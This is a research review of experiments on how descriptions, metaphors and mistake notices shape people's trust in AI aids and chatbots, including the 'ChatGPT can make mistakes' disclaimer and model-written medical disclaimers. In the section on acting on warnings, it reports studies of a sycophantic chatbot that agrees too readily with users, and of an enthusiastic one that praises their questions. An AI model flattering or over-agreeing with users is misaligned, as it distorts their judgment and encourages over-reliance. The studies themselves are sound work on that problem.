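The classic evidence predates modern machine learning. In three studies reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), Cameron University students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated decision aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they knew why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

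When the aid is reliable, the explanation helps, since the students would otherwise have rejected a lot of good advice. But Dzindolet and colleagues report that it increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. Knowing why an aid makes mistakes doesn't reduce how many it makes. Suppose that a student is right on 80% of slides and that an explanation leads them to follow the aid instead of their own judgment on a random fifth of slides. The student's accuracy rises by 0.2 × (90 − 80), or 2 percentage points, if the aid is right 90% of the time, but falls by 4 points if the aid is right 60% of the time.

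The result fits the predictability account better than the candor account. An error with a known cause looks less like a sign that the whole aid is broken, and a researcher running an experiment has less to lose by admitting a fault than a company selling the aid. Still, the students may have appreciated the researchers' openness, and comparing people with and without an explanation can't rule that out.

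To show that an explanation helped students predict the aid's errors, a study would also have to compare slides where the stated cause was present with slides where it was absent. Students who used the explanation to predict errors would follow the aid less when the cause was present and more when it was absent. If they followed it more in both cases, the explanation would only have reassured them.

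### Metaphors and attitudes

Other experiments change only what people hear or read about a system, while the system behaves the same for everyone. Most of these descriptions don't admit a specific weakness, but the experiments show how much a description alone can change what people think.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to plan a trip by chatting with what they believed was an AI. Four groups read different descriptions, which said the AI was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive. A fifth group read no metaphor. The replies actually came from customer-support workers, who searched a small database of flights and hotels and didn't know which description each participant had read. The researchers analyzed data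 from 140 people after excluding 13 who suspected they were chatting with a human.

The ratings below are averages on five-point scales. The last row comes from a separate group of 80 people who read a description but never used the system.

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
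| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it, without any chat | 1.50 | 2.95 |

A description that signaled low competence thus made people less interested in trying the system but more satisfied once they had used it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, the idea that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. However, participants' ratings suggest that few were disappointed. The average ease-of-use rating rose after the chat in both groups, by 1.61 points after a low-competence metaphor and by 0.48 after a high-competence one, so the high-competence group was, on average, less pleasantly surprised.

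A modest description could also improve attitudes in a third way, through contrast, if the system performs better than described. This doesn't require predictable errors or a candid developer. The human helpers could easily outperform a toddler, but a chatbot as limited as its description would not pleasantly surprise users. Khadpe and colleagues never varied the helper's competence, and they list this among the experiments still to do.

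The effect also seems to depend on an extreme description. In a second experiment with 20 people per group, intention to keep using the system averaged 4.42 when it was described as a "toddler", 3.55 as a "young student", 3.45 as a "recent graduate" and 3.35 as a trained professional. Only the toddler description differed significantly from any of the others. A developer is unlikely to describe a travel assistant as a toddler, and a more realistic understatement may have little effect.

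None of these ratings measures reliance. The helper listed flights and hotels rather than making recommendations that could be right or wrong, so participants had no bad advice to override. The wording of their messages did not differ significantly between metaphors, but people wrote more when the metaphor suggested a warm helper, such as a toddler or a professional (101 words compared with 82).

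### Warnings that people don't believe

Lowering expectations was harder in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023). In a laboratory, 64 participants chose which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told them that an AI would adjust the pace of the task to their stress, measured by electrodes on their fingers. There was no AI, and the pace was random throughout. Afterwards, 27 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, and 10 said they had not believed in it at all.

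Thirty-three participants read that the AI had reduced users' performance and raised their stress, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky". The other 31 read that it had improved performance and reduced stress. Everyone then did 200 trials with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it supposedly off. Participants estimated that they would get, or had gotten, about 142 answers right with the AI on and 130 with it off, averaged over estimates made before and after the task. The description made no detectable difference to these estimates.

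Kloft and colleagues conclude that positive expectations of AI are robust to negative descriptions, but their data are also consistent with a moderate effect. Participants answered a seven-point question about whether the AI would improve their overall performance. The estimates from the statistical model were about 0.3 points above neutral for readers of the negative description and about 0.7 points above for readers of the positive one. The uncertainty interval for this difference runs from almost zero to a full point.

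An online follow-up suggests that some people had not taken in the warning. All 90 participants read a negative description and answered questions about it, but only 46 had to get every answer right before continuing.

| Expectation after reading the negative description | No correct answers required | Correct answers required |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance with the AI (neutral is 4 of 7) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
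| Speed with the AI (neutral is 50 of 100) | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Extra correct answers expected with the AI, out of 200 | 20 | 3 |

Making sure people understood the warning removed most of the increase in correct answers that they expected from using the AI, and the remaining increase of 3 could easily be due to chance. These readers still expected to do somewhat better and work faster with an AI they knew had made other people perform worse. When participants explained their expectations, they most often described AI as a helpful assistant, and only 4 of the 90 said it would get in the way.

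The follow-up had no group with a positive or neutral description, so it measures the benefit of checking comprehension, not the effect of the warning. It does show that researchers can easily underestimate how much a warning could do if they don't check whether people understood it. A user who clicks past a limitation statement resembles the participants who could continue even with wrong answers.

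### Belief and performance

Expecting help may slightly improve a person's own work. In the laboratory, participants averaged 604 milliseconds per response and 90.1% accuracy with the sham AI on, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% with it off. Practice had a larger effect on speed, with participants responding 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. Accuracy and response time did not differ detectably between the two descriptions.

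*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch et al., 2022) reports two earlier online experiments that gave people word puzzles supposedly selected by an AI that analyzed their webcam image. A description of this adaptive AI raised people's expectations and, in the second experiment, their ratings of their own performance, but it did not significantly affect their error rate.

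Neither sham AI gave advice, so participants had none to follow or override. The experiments therefore measured belief in AI and people's own performance, but not over-reliance. A person who expects an AI to help despite reading a warning might also accept its wrong answers, but that needs a separate test.

### Machines, tools and companions

The most recent framing experiments include advice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three videos about language models, each up to five minutes long. One explained how the models generate text, one described the tasks they are suited to, and one presented them as social companions. The videos shared an introduction, conclusion and narrator. A fourth group watched no video.

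The first study, in November 2024, measured only beliefs and attitudes. Its 470 participants were US adults without specialized knowledge of AI or computer science. On seven-point scales, they rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, and how much they trusted the models' outputs. The capacity ratings averaged 2.76 among those who watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. But those who watched the companion video did not trust the outputs more. Trust averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between.

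In August 2025, another 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. Beside each question they saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious AI whose text GPT-4o had generated in advance. Theta was right on half the questions. Half of its right responses and half of its wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the area is closed to divers.

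| Video | Final answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.487). The tool video produced the highest trust ratings in the first study but was followed by the lowest agreement here, although the two studies used different people. The pattern is consistent with *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on automated systems in which Lee and See (2004) concluded that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it.

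The machine video did change which responses people accepted. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85.2% for consistent responses to 62.3% for self-contradictory ones, a drop of about 23 percentage points. Among people who watched the machine video, it fell about 30 points, from 87.3% to 57.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine helps people stay vigilant.

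Greater vigilance could not have helped much in this experiment. Contradictory responses were right exactly as often as consistent ones, so rejecting more of them would have lost as many correct answers as it gained. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction may well be a sign of error, and rejecting contradictory responses might then reduce over-reliance. Participants showed no sign of recognizing errors in any other way. They agreed with 70.7% of Theta's correct answers and 79.7% of its incorrect ones, a difference that was not quite significant.

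### Why the results conflict

Low expectations led to better ratings after use in the travel experiment, but not in the letter task. In the letter task, people who had read the negative description agreed less that the AI had made the task easier (3.36 compared with 4.19 on a seven-point scale), and they rated it no better on any other question. The results probably differed because people could see the travel helper do its job and compare it with the description. The letter task had no AI to observe, so participants may have used the description to interpret an ambiguous experience. Many chatbot answers are closer to the letter task, because users often can't see whether an answer is right.

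The wording also differed. "Toddler" and "inexperienced teenager" are short and familiar, and the two metaphors lowered expected ease of use by an average of 0.6 points compared with no metaphor. The negative description of the sham AI was a longer text that people could skim, and they had to believe the odd premise that researchers were testing an AI that made its users worse.

The results of the soldier-detection studies and the language-model videos also seem to conflict. Students in the soldier-detection studies relied more on an aid after learning why it might err, while learning how language models work left overall reliance unchanged and reduced it for contradictory answers. But the students had lost trust in their aid after watching it fail, and an explanation could restore that trust. The people using Theta never found out which of its answers were wrong. The students' explanation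 also addressed their own aid's errors, whereas the videos covered language models in general.

Of these studies, only the one with the soldiers gave users a reason for an aid's errors and then measured whether they relied on the aid. Its most important comparison is between reliable aids and aids that didn't deserve the extra trust. A developer who tests a limitation statement only on a good system could mistake general reassurance for better judgment, because users who follow a good system more often become more accurate whether they are judging it better or are just reassured.

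## Do notices that AI can make mistakes change what chatbot users do?

Many chatbots display a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The first sentence is a disclaimer that applies equally to every answer. The second is an instruction to check, but users must decide which information is important and where to check it.

The museum example assumed that a general warning makes people override an AI more often in randomly chosen cases, so they get fewer answers right when the AI is more accurate than they are. A notice could also remind people to use what they already know, which would mainly help them reject wrong answers, even though it doesn't tell them which answers are wrong. Experiments with chatbots offer some support for this second possibility, but the experiment whose notice was most like a real product's found no detectable effect.

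### Do people follow the advice less?

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the notice quoted above in a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short patient cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. One group saw the notice displayed prominently, and the other saw only the feedback.

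The rate of changed diagnoses was 15.9% with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no difference. Starting from 15.3%, that interval means the notice could have cut changes to about 8% or raised them to about 32%. This conversion is rough because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between students. Still, the results are consistent with a sizable effect in either direction, so the claim in the trial's title is too strong.

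The interval is wide partly because students changed their diagnosis in only about 87 of 558 decisions. Kıyak and colleagues think the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could hardly lower it, which they call a "behavioural floor". As evidence, they compare the average weight of advice, 0.15, with an average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. But the students had only two diagnoses to choose from, so they couldn't move part of the way toward the advice. Each decision has a weight of 0 or 1, and the average is just the share of changed diagnoses. Someone who would move 30% of the way in a numerical task might keep their diagnosis here and add nothing to the average.

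The design also discouraged students from changing their answers. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and each case deliberately included signs of both diagnoses, so they could always defend their first choice. The trial can't show whether students distrusted ChatGPT in particular, because it had no comparison group that received the same advice from a human.

Medical training does not always protect people from a chatbot's errors. In a trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious cases, and about 70% did. Physicians who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free suggestions. The trial did not test a notice, but it clearly showed some over-reliance that a notice might reduce.

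The ambiguous cases also limit what the students' trial can show. No diagnosis was clearly correct, so switching diagnoses was neither over-reliance nor appropriate reliance, and even a large drop in switching would not have shown that the notice improved decisions. The notice may have encouraged reflection. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of those who had not seen it (p = 0.059).

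Bo and colleagues used questions with known answers in their 2025 experiment with GPT-4o. In one of four groups, every piece of advice ended with a reminder: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The reminder also explained that the AI "may not have complete information about your context". A control group saw the same advice without the reminder. The roughly 100 people in each group answered two hard LSAT logic questions, with five options each, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered every question once before seeing the advice and again afterward.

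Each cell in the table below gives the control group's figure first and the reminder group's second. RLR is the rate of following good advice, RSR is the rate of rejecting bad advice, and ARR compares how often people follow good and bad advice. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

| Task, and what counts as reliance | RLR | RSR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: switching to the AI's answer | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.44, 0.56 | 1.17, 1.62* |
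| Beans: any movement toward the advice | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.15, 0.22 | 1.07, 1.17 |
| Beans: moving more than halfway | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.39, 0.47 | 1.32, 1.38 |
| Beans: adopting the advice almost entirely | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.68, 0.79* | 1.45, 1.91 |

On the logic questions, the reminder was the only one of the three interventions that significantly improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04 for ARR). Most of the gain came from rejecting bad advice more often (p = 0.05). The small rise in following good advice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The evidence is not strong, because each group made only about 174 relevant decisions, and multiplying the p-value for ARR by three to correct for testing three interventions gives 0.12.

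The practical gain was also small. Participants' first answers were right 36% of the time. If people resisted bad advice equally often whether their first answer was right or wrong, the rates in the table imply that about 47% of final answers were correct without the reminder and 51% with it. The experiment was too small to detect such a difference, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Across all groups, people who always chose correctly between their own answer and the advice would have scored about 62%.

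In the bean-jar task, the reminder made people move less toward the advice on average (p = 0.03), but it did not significantly improve ARR at any cut-off. Bo and colleagues suggest that the longer, more detailed advice on beans led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to ignore it. The bean advice was also harder to evaluate, because many of the beans were hidden, while a reader can compare a logical argument with the text of the question. The researchers asked participants not to consult other sources, so people told to "verify" the advice could only reread it and think again.

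Half of the logic advice was wrong, so general caution did little to reduce accuracy, as with the even split for text A in the LeafCheck example. Suppose a notice makes people follow good advice 6 percentage points less often and bad advice 12 points less often. If they are right 36% of the time on their own, they would get about as many answers right as without the notice when half the advice is wrong, but about 3 fewer in 100 when the AI is right 90% of the time.

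The reminder may not provoke that reaction, since people who saw it followed good logic advice at least as often as the control group. On the bean jars, however, RLR was 6 points lower at one cut-off and 8 points lower at another. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A 2024 classroom experiment had a result in the same direction as the logic result, but it fell just short of statistical significance. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues studied 199 students in a university databases course. The students answered a difficult question that could have several correct options, then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutoring chatbot. For some students, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to end every reply with a caution. The wording varied, and one example was "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

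The chatbot often gave poor help with this question, and the average score fell by 0.10 out of 1 after students used it. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the cautions and by 0.14 among those who did not (p = 0.06). Students who saw the cautions changed slightly fewer of their selections, 1.04 compared with 1.26, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Bo, Kumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their discussion that the cautions improved performance. Even if they did, any text that made students ignore the chatbot would have helped, because using it lowered scores on average. The result is little evidence of how the same cautions would affect students with a reliable tutor.

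Students who saw the cautions also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22 (p = 0.03). The researchers think the cautions may have prompted them to add more explanation and detail to their questions. This may reflect more careful use, but the experiment did not record whether students checked the answers against their lecture notes.

The same experiment tested two descriptions of what the tutor was for. Before using it, some students read its full instructions, others read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and a third group read an unrelated text. Neither description significantly affected scores. On a seven-point scale, the descriptions raised students' expectations of the tutor's helpfulness by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 for the unrelated text. After use, ratings fell by 1.28 points among students who had read a description and 0.83 among those who had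 not. The descriptions seem to have raised expectations that the tutor's answers then failed to meet.

### Do people believe the answers less?

A general notice can help people tell true answers from false ones. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 US adults 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle falsehood and six contained a blatant one. For example, one true answer included the color white, which the subtle version changed to a "pale violet hue" and the blatant version changed to neon green. About half of the participants saw this notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

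Participants rated how accurate each answer was, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Type of answer | Average rating without the notice | Average rating with the notice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | 0.671 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 0.026 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 0.002 |

The notice lowered ratings of false answers without lowering ratings of true ones. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as spotting a falsehood, the notice raised the share of subtle falsehoods that participants spotted from 25.3% to 31.8%, and the share of blatant ones from 48.4% to 57.4%. That is about one more of the 12 false answers per participant.

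The notice didn't identify which answers were false, so participants must have made better use of knowledge or reasoning skills they already had. When asked why they judged an answer to be false, 71% mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58% mentioned errors of logic and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. Nahar and colleagues point out that extra motivation can't help people who lack the relevant knowledge, and that their participants may have been better at recognizing falsehoods than the general public. The assumption that general caution leads users to override answers at random may therefore be too pessimistic for users who know something about the subject, but about right for those who don't.

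The notice was probably more effective in the experiment than it would be in ordinary use, because two-thirds of the answers were false and participants had to rate the accuracy of every one, which chatbot users don't normally do. The experiment also measured beliefs more than behavior. Participants could click buttons to like, dislike or share each answer. With the notice, they disliked 30.8% of answers, up from 26.6% without it, and the increase came from false answers. But the notice did not significantly reduce how often they liked or shared false answers.

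In a preregistered German experiment published in 2026, a notice about a chatbot's limitations did not significantly change how credible people found its information (p = 0.152) or how trustworthy they found the chatbot (p = 0.114). The 508 participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation in which a fictitious chatbot answered questions about it. One group also read the notice, which said that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. The notice slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

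This result is compatible with the one from Nahar and colleagues, who also found that a notice did not change ratings of true answers. Everything in the sunscreen conversation was correct, so the study could not test whether the German notice helps people reject false information.

Many people may also have missed the notice. In the German experiment, 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources, but excluding them from the analysis did not reveal an effect. How credible participants found the information was related far more strongly to their existing attitudes toward chatbots (Cohen's f, a common measure of effect size, was 0.51) than to the notice (0.06).

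Asking people how much a notice influenced them is not a reliable way to measure its effect. In a small survey in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 participants rated the influence of disclaimers at 3.12 out of 5 for texts without one and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with one.

### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things. The table separates attitudes and beliefs from verification and from reliance.

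| Experiment | Attitude or belief | Verification | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues, medical students | Not reported | Not reported | No detectable change |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | Advice rated less helpful (both tasks together) | Outside sources not allowed | ARR rose from 1.17 to 1.62 |
| Bo and colleagues, bean jars | As above | Outside sources not allowed | Less movement toward the advice, no significant gain in ARR |
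| Bo, Kumar and colleagues, classroom | No significant change | Not measured | Smaller fall in scores, not significant |
| Nahar and colleagues, true and false answers | False answers rated less accurate, true ones unchanged | Not measured | Not measured; likes and shares unchanged |
| German sunscreen experiment | No significant change in credibility or trustworthiness | Not measured | Not measured |

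The studies disagree largely because only some gave participants wrong answers to reject. The medical cases had no clearly wrong diagnosis and the sunscreen conversation contained no errors, so neither experiment could have detected the kind of improvement seen with the logic questions and the false answers from GPT-3.5. The bean jar experiment is an exception. Its participants saw plenty of bad advice but did not get significantly better at telling it from good advice, perhaps because they had too little information to judge it.

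The experiments with more encouraging results also exposed people to far more errors than they would tolerate in a useful chatbot. Half of the logic advice was wrong, as were two-thirds of the answers that Nahar and colleagues used. When errors are frequent, a notice can help people catch more of them. Frequent errors may also make the notice more believable, since someone who has just read a claim about neon green has more reason to take a warning about inaccurate facts seriously than someone whose chatbot has been right for weeks.

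The less people rely on a chatbot without a notice, the less a notice can reduce their reliance. In the control group on the logic questions, participants followed 56% of the bad advice, while the medical students without a notice changed their diagnosis only 15% of the time. However, stated distrust is a poor guide to how much people rely on a chatbot. Before the classroom experiment, the students rated their trust in chatbot answers at only 3.15 out of 7, yet using the tutor still lowered their scores and raised their confidence in their answers by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

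Wording may matter too. The reminder on the logic questions appeared within the advice and gave a reason to be careful: the chatbot might not know the user's circumstances. The notice on the GPT-3.5 answers named the kinds of information that might be wrong. ChatGPT's notice does neither, and the medical students may have seen it often enough to stop noticing it. But these experiments used different tasks, participants and error rates, and none compared two wordings on the same task, so they can't show how much of the difference in results is due to wording.

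### Who checks a chatbot's answers?

Three of the notices told people to check, verify or double-check, but none of the experiments recorded whether people consulted another source as a result. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded what people consulted but did not vary any notice, so it can show who checks a chatbot's answers without being told to, and how much room there is for a notice to change that.

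The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice factual questions, such as the year a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 already on the screen. Three of these answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

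Most participants either always checked the answers or never did. Eighty-two visited at least one page other than an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for only some. In the researchers' statistical model, lasting differences between people account for about 90% of the variation in checking that the measured factors don't explain, and differences between questions account for almost none.

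Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people checked an answer. For each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds that a person would check an answer on a non-AI page were about 15 times lower. People were also more likely to check when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Familiarity with the topic and knowledge about chatbots did not significantly predict checking.

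People were also not detectably more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones (p = 0.922), so their checking was hardly better targeted than checking answers at random.

The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because participants rated their trust after the task and rated each question's difficulty after answering it. Someone who had looked up an answer and found the chatbot wrong might then have reported less trust. The search button, the browser extension and the knowledge that researchers were watching may also have led people to check more than they do at home.

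Even so, the pattern suggests that a notice would have to persuade the 63 people who never checked answers. The 82 who always checked could not check more answers, although a notice might lead them to check more thoroughly. Checking was least common among people who trusted chatbots most. If they trust a chatbot because it has usually served them well, they may learn nothing new from a notice that it can make mistakes.

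Lowering users' trust would not necessarily improve their answers. People with more trust in chatbots were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right (p = 0.005), but less likely to do so when it was wrong (p = 0.028). A notice that made everyone a little more suspicious could therefore reduce errors when the chatbot is wrong but increase them when it is right. Knowing more about chatbots, by contrast, was associated with better answers when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.012), with no significant difference when it was right.

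A chatbot's style can also work against a notice. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned some participants a chatbot that used emojis, praised their questions and offered further help, and others a neutral version whose initial answers contained the same facts. People agreed with the enthusiastic version's wrong answers more often (p = 0.030), but the researchers detected no difference in how often they checked. A warm, enthusiastic answer may therefore encourage the over-reliance that a caution beneath it is meant to discourage.

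Checking did not reliably help. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate (p = 0.663), while those who opened more pages from other AI tools were slightly more accurate (p = 0.008). These associations may not show the effect of checking, since people may open more pages when they find a question difficult. The choice of questions probably also made checking less useful. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which web sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A participant who followed the advice to "Check important info" could therefore find the chatbot's mistake repeated on another website.

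## What happens when the same warning appears every time?

Participants in the chatbot experiments saw a notice for a few minutes, while regular users see the same notice for months. The measured effect may not last that long.

### From noticing to acting

A warning changes a decision only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Two experiments from 2026 show that success at one of these steps doesn't guarantee success at the next.

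*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 97.8% of people who saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI before a chat remembered it afterwards, compared with 79.1% of those who saw a disclosure of the chatbot's intent to persuade. These figures probably overstate how many people noticed the texts, because 29.5% of a control group said they remembered an AI label they had never been shown. If false memories of the intent disclosure were equally common, only about 70% of the people who saw it really remembered it.

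Almost everyone noticed the label, but few learned anything new from it, since 98% of the control group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The intent disclosure was less memorable but more informative, and the researchers conclude that it reduced persuasion.

People can also believe a warning without acting on it. Researchers recruited 2,800 people for *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), and those who had been in a dispute discussed it with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that was too ready to agree with them. Some saw a banner above the chat that warned of this tendency, and others saw the same warning with a statement of the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence, which the researchers measured by asking how right people felt and whether they intended to repair the relationship.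 The warnings may have failed to reduce that influence because they gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot but no impartial opinion to replace its answer.

### Habituation and alert fatigue

Habituation is a weakening response to something that repeats unchanged, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings because too many of them turn out not to matter. Doctors experience it when they see so many warnings about harmless drug combinations in their prescribing software that they also dismiss the warning about a dangerous one. Habituation requires only repetition, whereas alert fatigue also depends on how often the warnings matter.

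*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes a laboratory study in which more than half of participants ignored warnings about the security of a web connection. In another study, 53% ignored warnings on an online banking site and entered their passwords. These figures don't show that repetition caused people to ignore the warnings.

A brain-imaging experiment provides more direct evidence. Participants' response to security warnings had already weakened by the second showing and kept weakening steadily with further repetitions. Habituation can also spread from one system to another, so someone who has learned to click past other warnings may ignore a chatbot's notice on the first day.

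It is unclear how far these results apply to a line of text under a chat box. A weaker brain response could mean that people recognize a warning faster, rather than that they have stopped heeding it. People may also notice a chatbot's disclaimer even less than a security warning, because many security warnings interrupt the user and require a click, while the disclaimer requires no action. A fixed sign on a wall may be a closer comparison. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) describes research by Kim and Wogalter on unchanging safety signs in industrial workplaces. The signs failed to hold workers' attention in the long term, and Kim and Wogalter recommended changing or embellishing them.

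A warning can also lose its effect because users find that the chatbot's answers are usually right. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, about 36% of users who check 20 answers will find no errors. At an error rate of 1%, about 82% will find none. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes a survey respondent who used to check answers but had "become more trusting" after using AI for a long time. Redesigning the warning might make such users notice it again, but it wouldn't change their conclusion that checking isn't worth the effort.

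To separate the two causes, researchers would need people who see the notice for the first time after months of using the chatbot. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides the effect of a decision aid at a given time into an immediate effect and a habituation effect:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The same division works for a notice. Suppose that an experiment measured the share of answers that users check:

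| Group | First week | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the notice | 20% | 15% |
| Sees the notice for the first time | 30% | 25% |
| Has seen the notice throughout | – | 17% |

People who saw the notice throughout went from checking 30% of answers to 17%. Checking also fell by 5 points among people without a notice, so habituation accounts for only 8 of the 13 points. After six months, the notice would still raise checking by 10 points among people new to it, but by only 2 points among people used to it.

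### A week of warnings in real conversations

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings during ordinary chatbot use. They recruited 45 people in the US who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A browser extension sent each answer from ChatGPT or Claude to a second language model, by default from a different company, to check for 14 kinds of problems, such as invented facts, unjustified certainty and flattery. The extension only recorded the results in the first week, then displayed them under each answer in the second. The results appeared in green for no issues, yellow for low risk and red for high risk, and users could click for an explanation.

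The extension flagged 1,537 of the 3,503 answers in the second week, or 43.9%. Excluding flags that repeated a recent one leaves 1,094 warnings, about 24 per person that week. Over 90% of the flagged answers were low risk. Nearly all participants reported becoming more aware of potential harms from AI, but the researchers found that greater awareness did not necessarily lead to noticeable changes in behavior. The warnings in the experiment with the sycophantic chatbot also had a clearer effect on people's thinking than on their behavior.

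Participants could earn up to $40 extra for rating at least 25 warnings, which gave them a reason to notice the warnings that ordinary users don't have. The study couldn't show whether attention would fade over months because the warnings were visible for only one week. It also had no separate control group, so other differences between the two weeks could have hidden or imitated an effect.

The warning extension could cause alert fatigue because it flags so many answers and people can reasonably disagree about the flags. In 100 conversations that Elangovan and colleagues labeled themselves, the extension agreed with their labels 75% of the time on whether a conversation contained any issue. An independent human reviewer agreed with the labels 71% of the time. Users can lower the extension's sensitivity to get fewer warnings, but they will then probably miss more real problems. Participants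 still found the extension minimally disruptive, at least during the week of the study.

### Where, when and in what words

Moving a fixed notice, such as ChatGPT's, or making it bold could help people see it, but there is little evidence that either change affects their decisions. In a small survey by Todkar, the influence people reported did not differ significantly between notices in small print at the end, in bold print at the end and in a banner at the top.

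Timing may matter more for health questions. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information. But in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reports that the Guardian found no such disclaimer when users first received medical advice. A reader who leaves after the first summary won't see a later warning. The article reports experts' concern about this delay but includes no experiment on its effects.

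Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 US residents in May 2025. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Most people therefore already believe that AI can make mistakes before they read a notice about it.

Respondents also highlighted words in sample notices that they found likable or helpful, and words they didn't. Positive marks outnumbered negative ones by about 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes" and by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". Kelley and colleagues recommend replacing vague, repeated warnings with clear instructions for checking, though they note that new users may need more reminders. But people can dislike a warning that works, and the survey didn't test whether either wording makes them check more. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about their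 habits, 75% said they check at least sometimes, which is hard to interpret without a record of what they do.

### Disclaimers that models write into their answers

A chatbot's answer can also contain a disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor". The language model writes this text, so it can vary between answers and can disappear when a developer releases a new model, even if the notice in the interface stays the same.

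*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models include such disclaimers. It counted explicit statements that the model is not a licensed medical professional and that its answer should not replace professional advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count, because it doesn't address the model's limitations.

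The researchers submitted 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to each model three times. They ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years below are the models' release years. Each percentage is an average across models.

| Year of model | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
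| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

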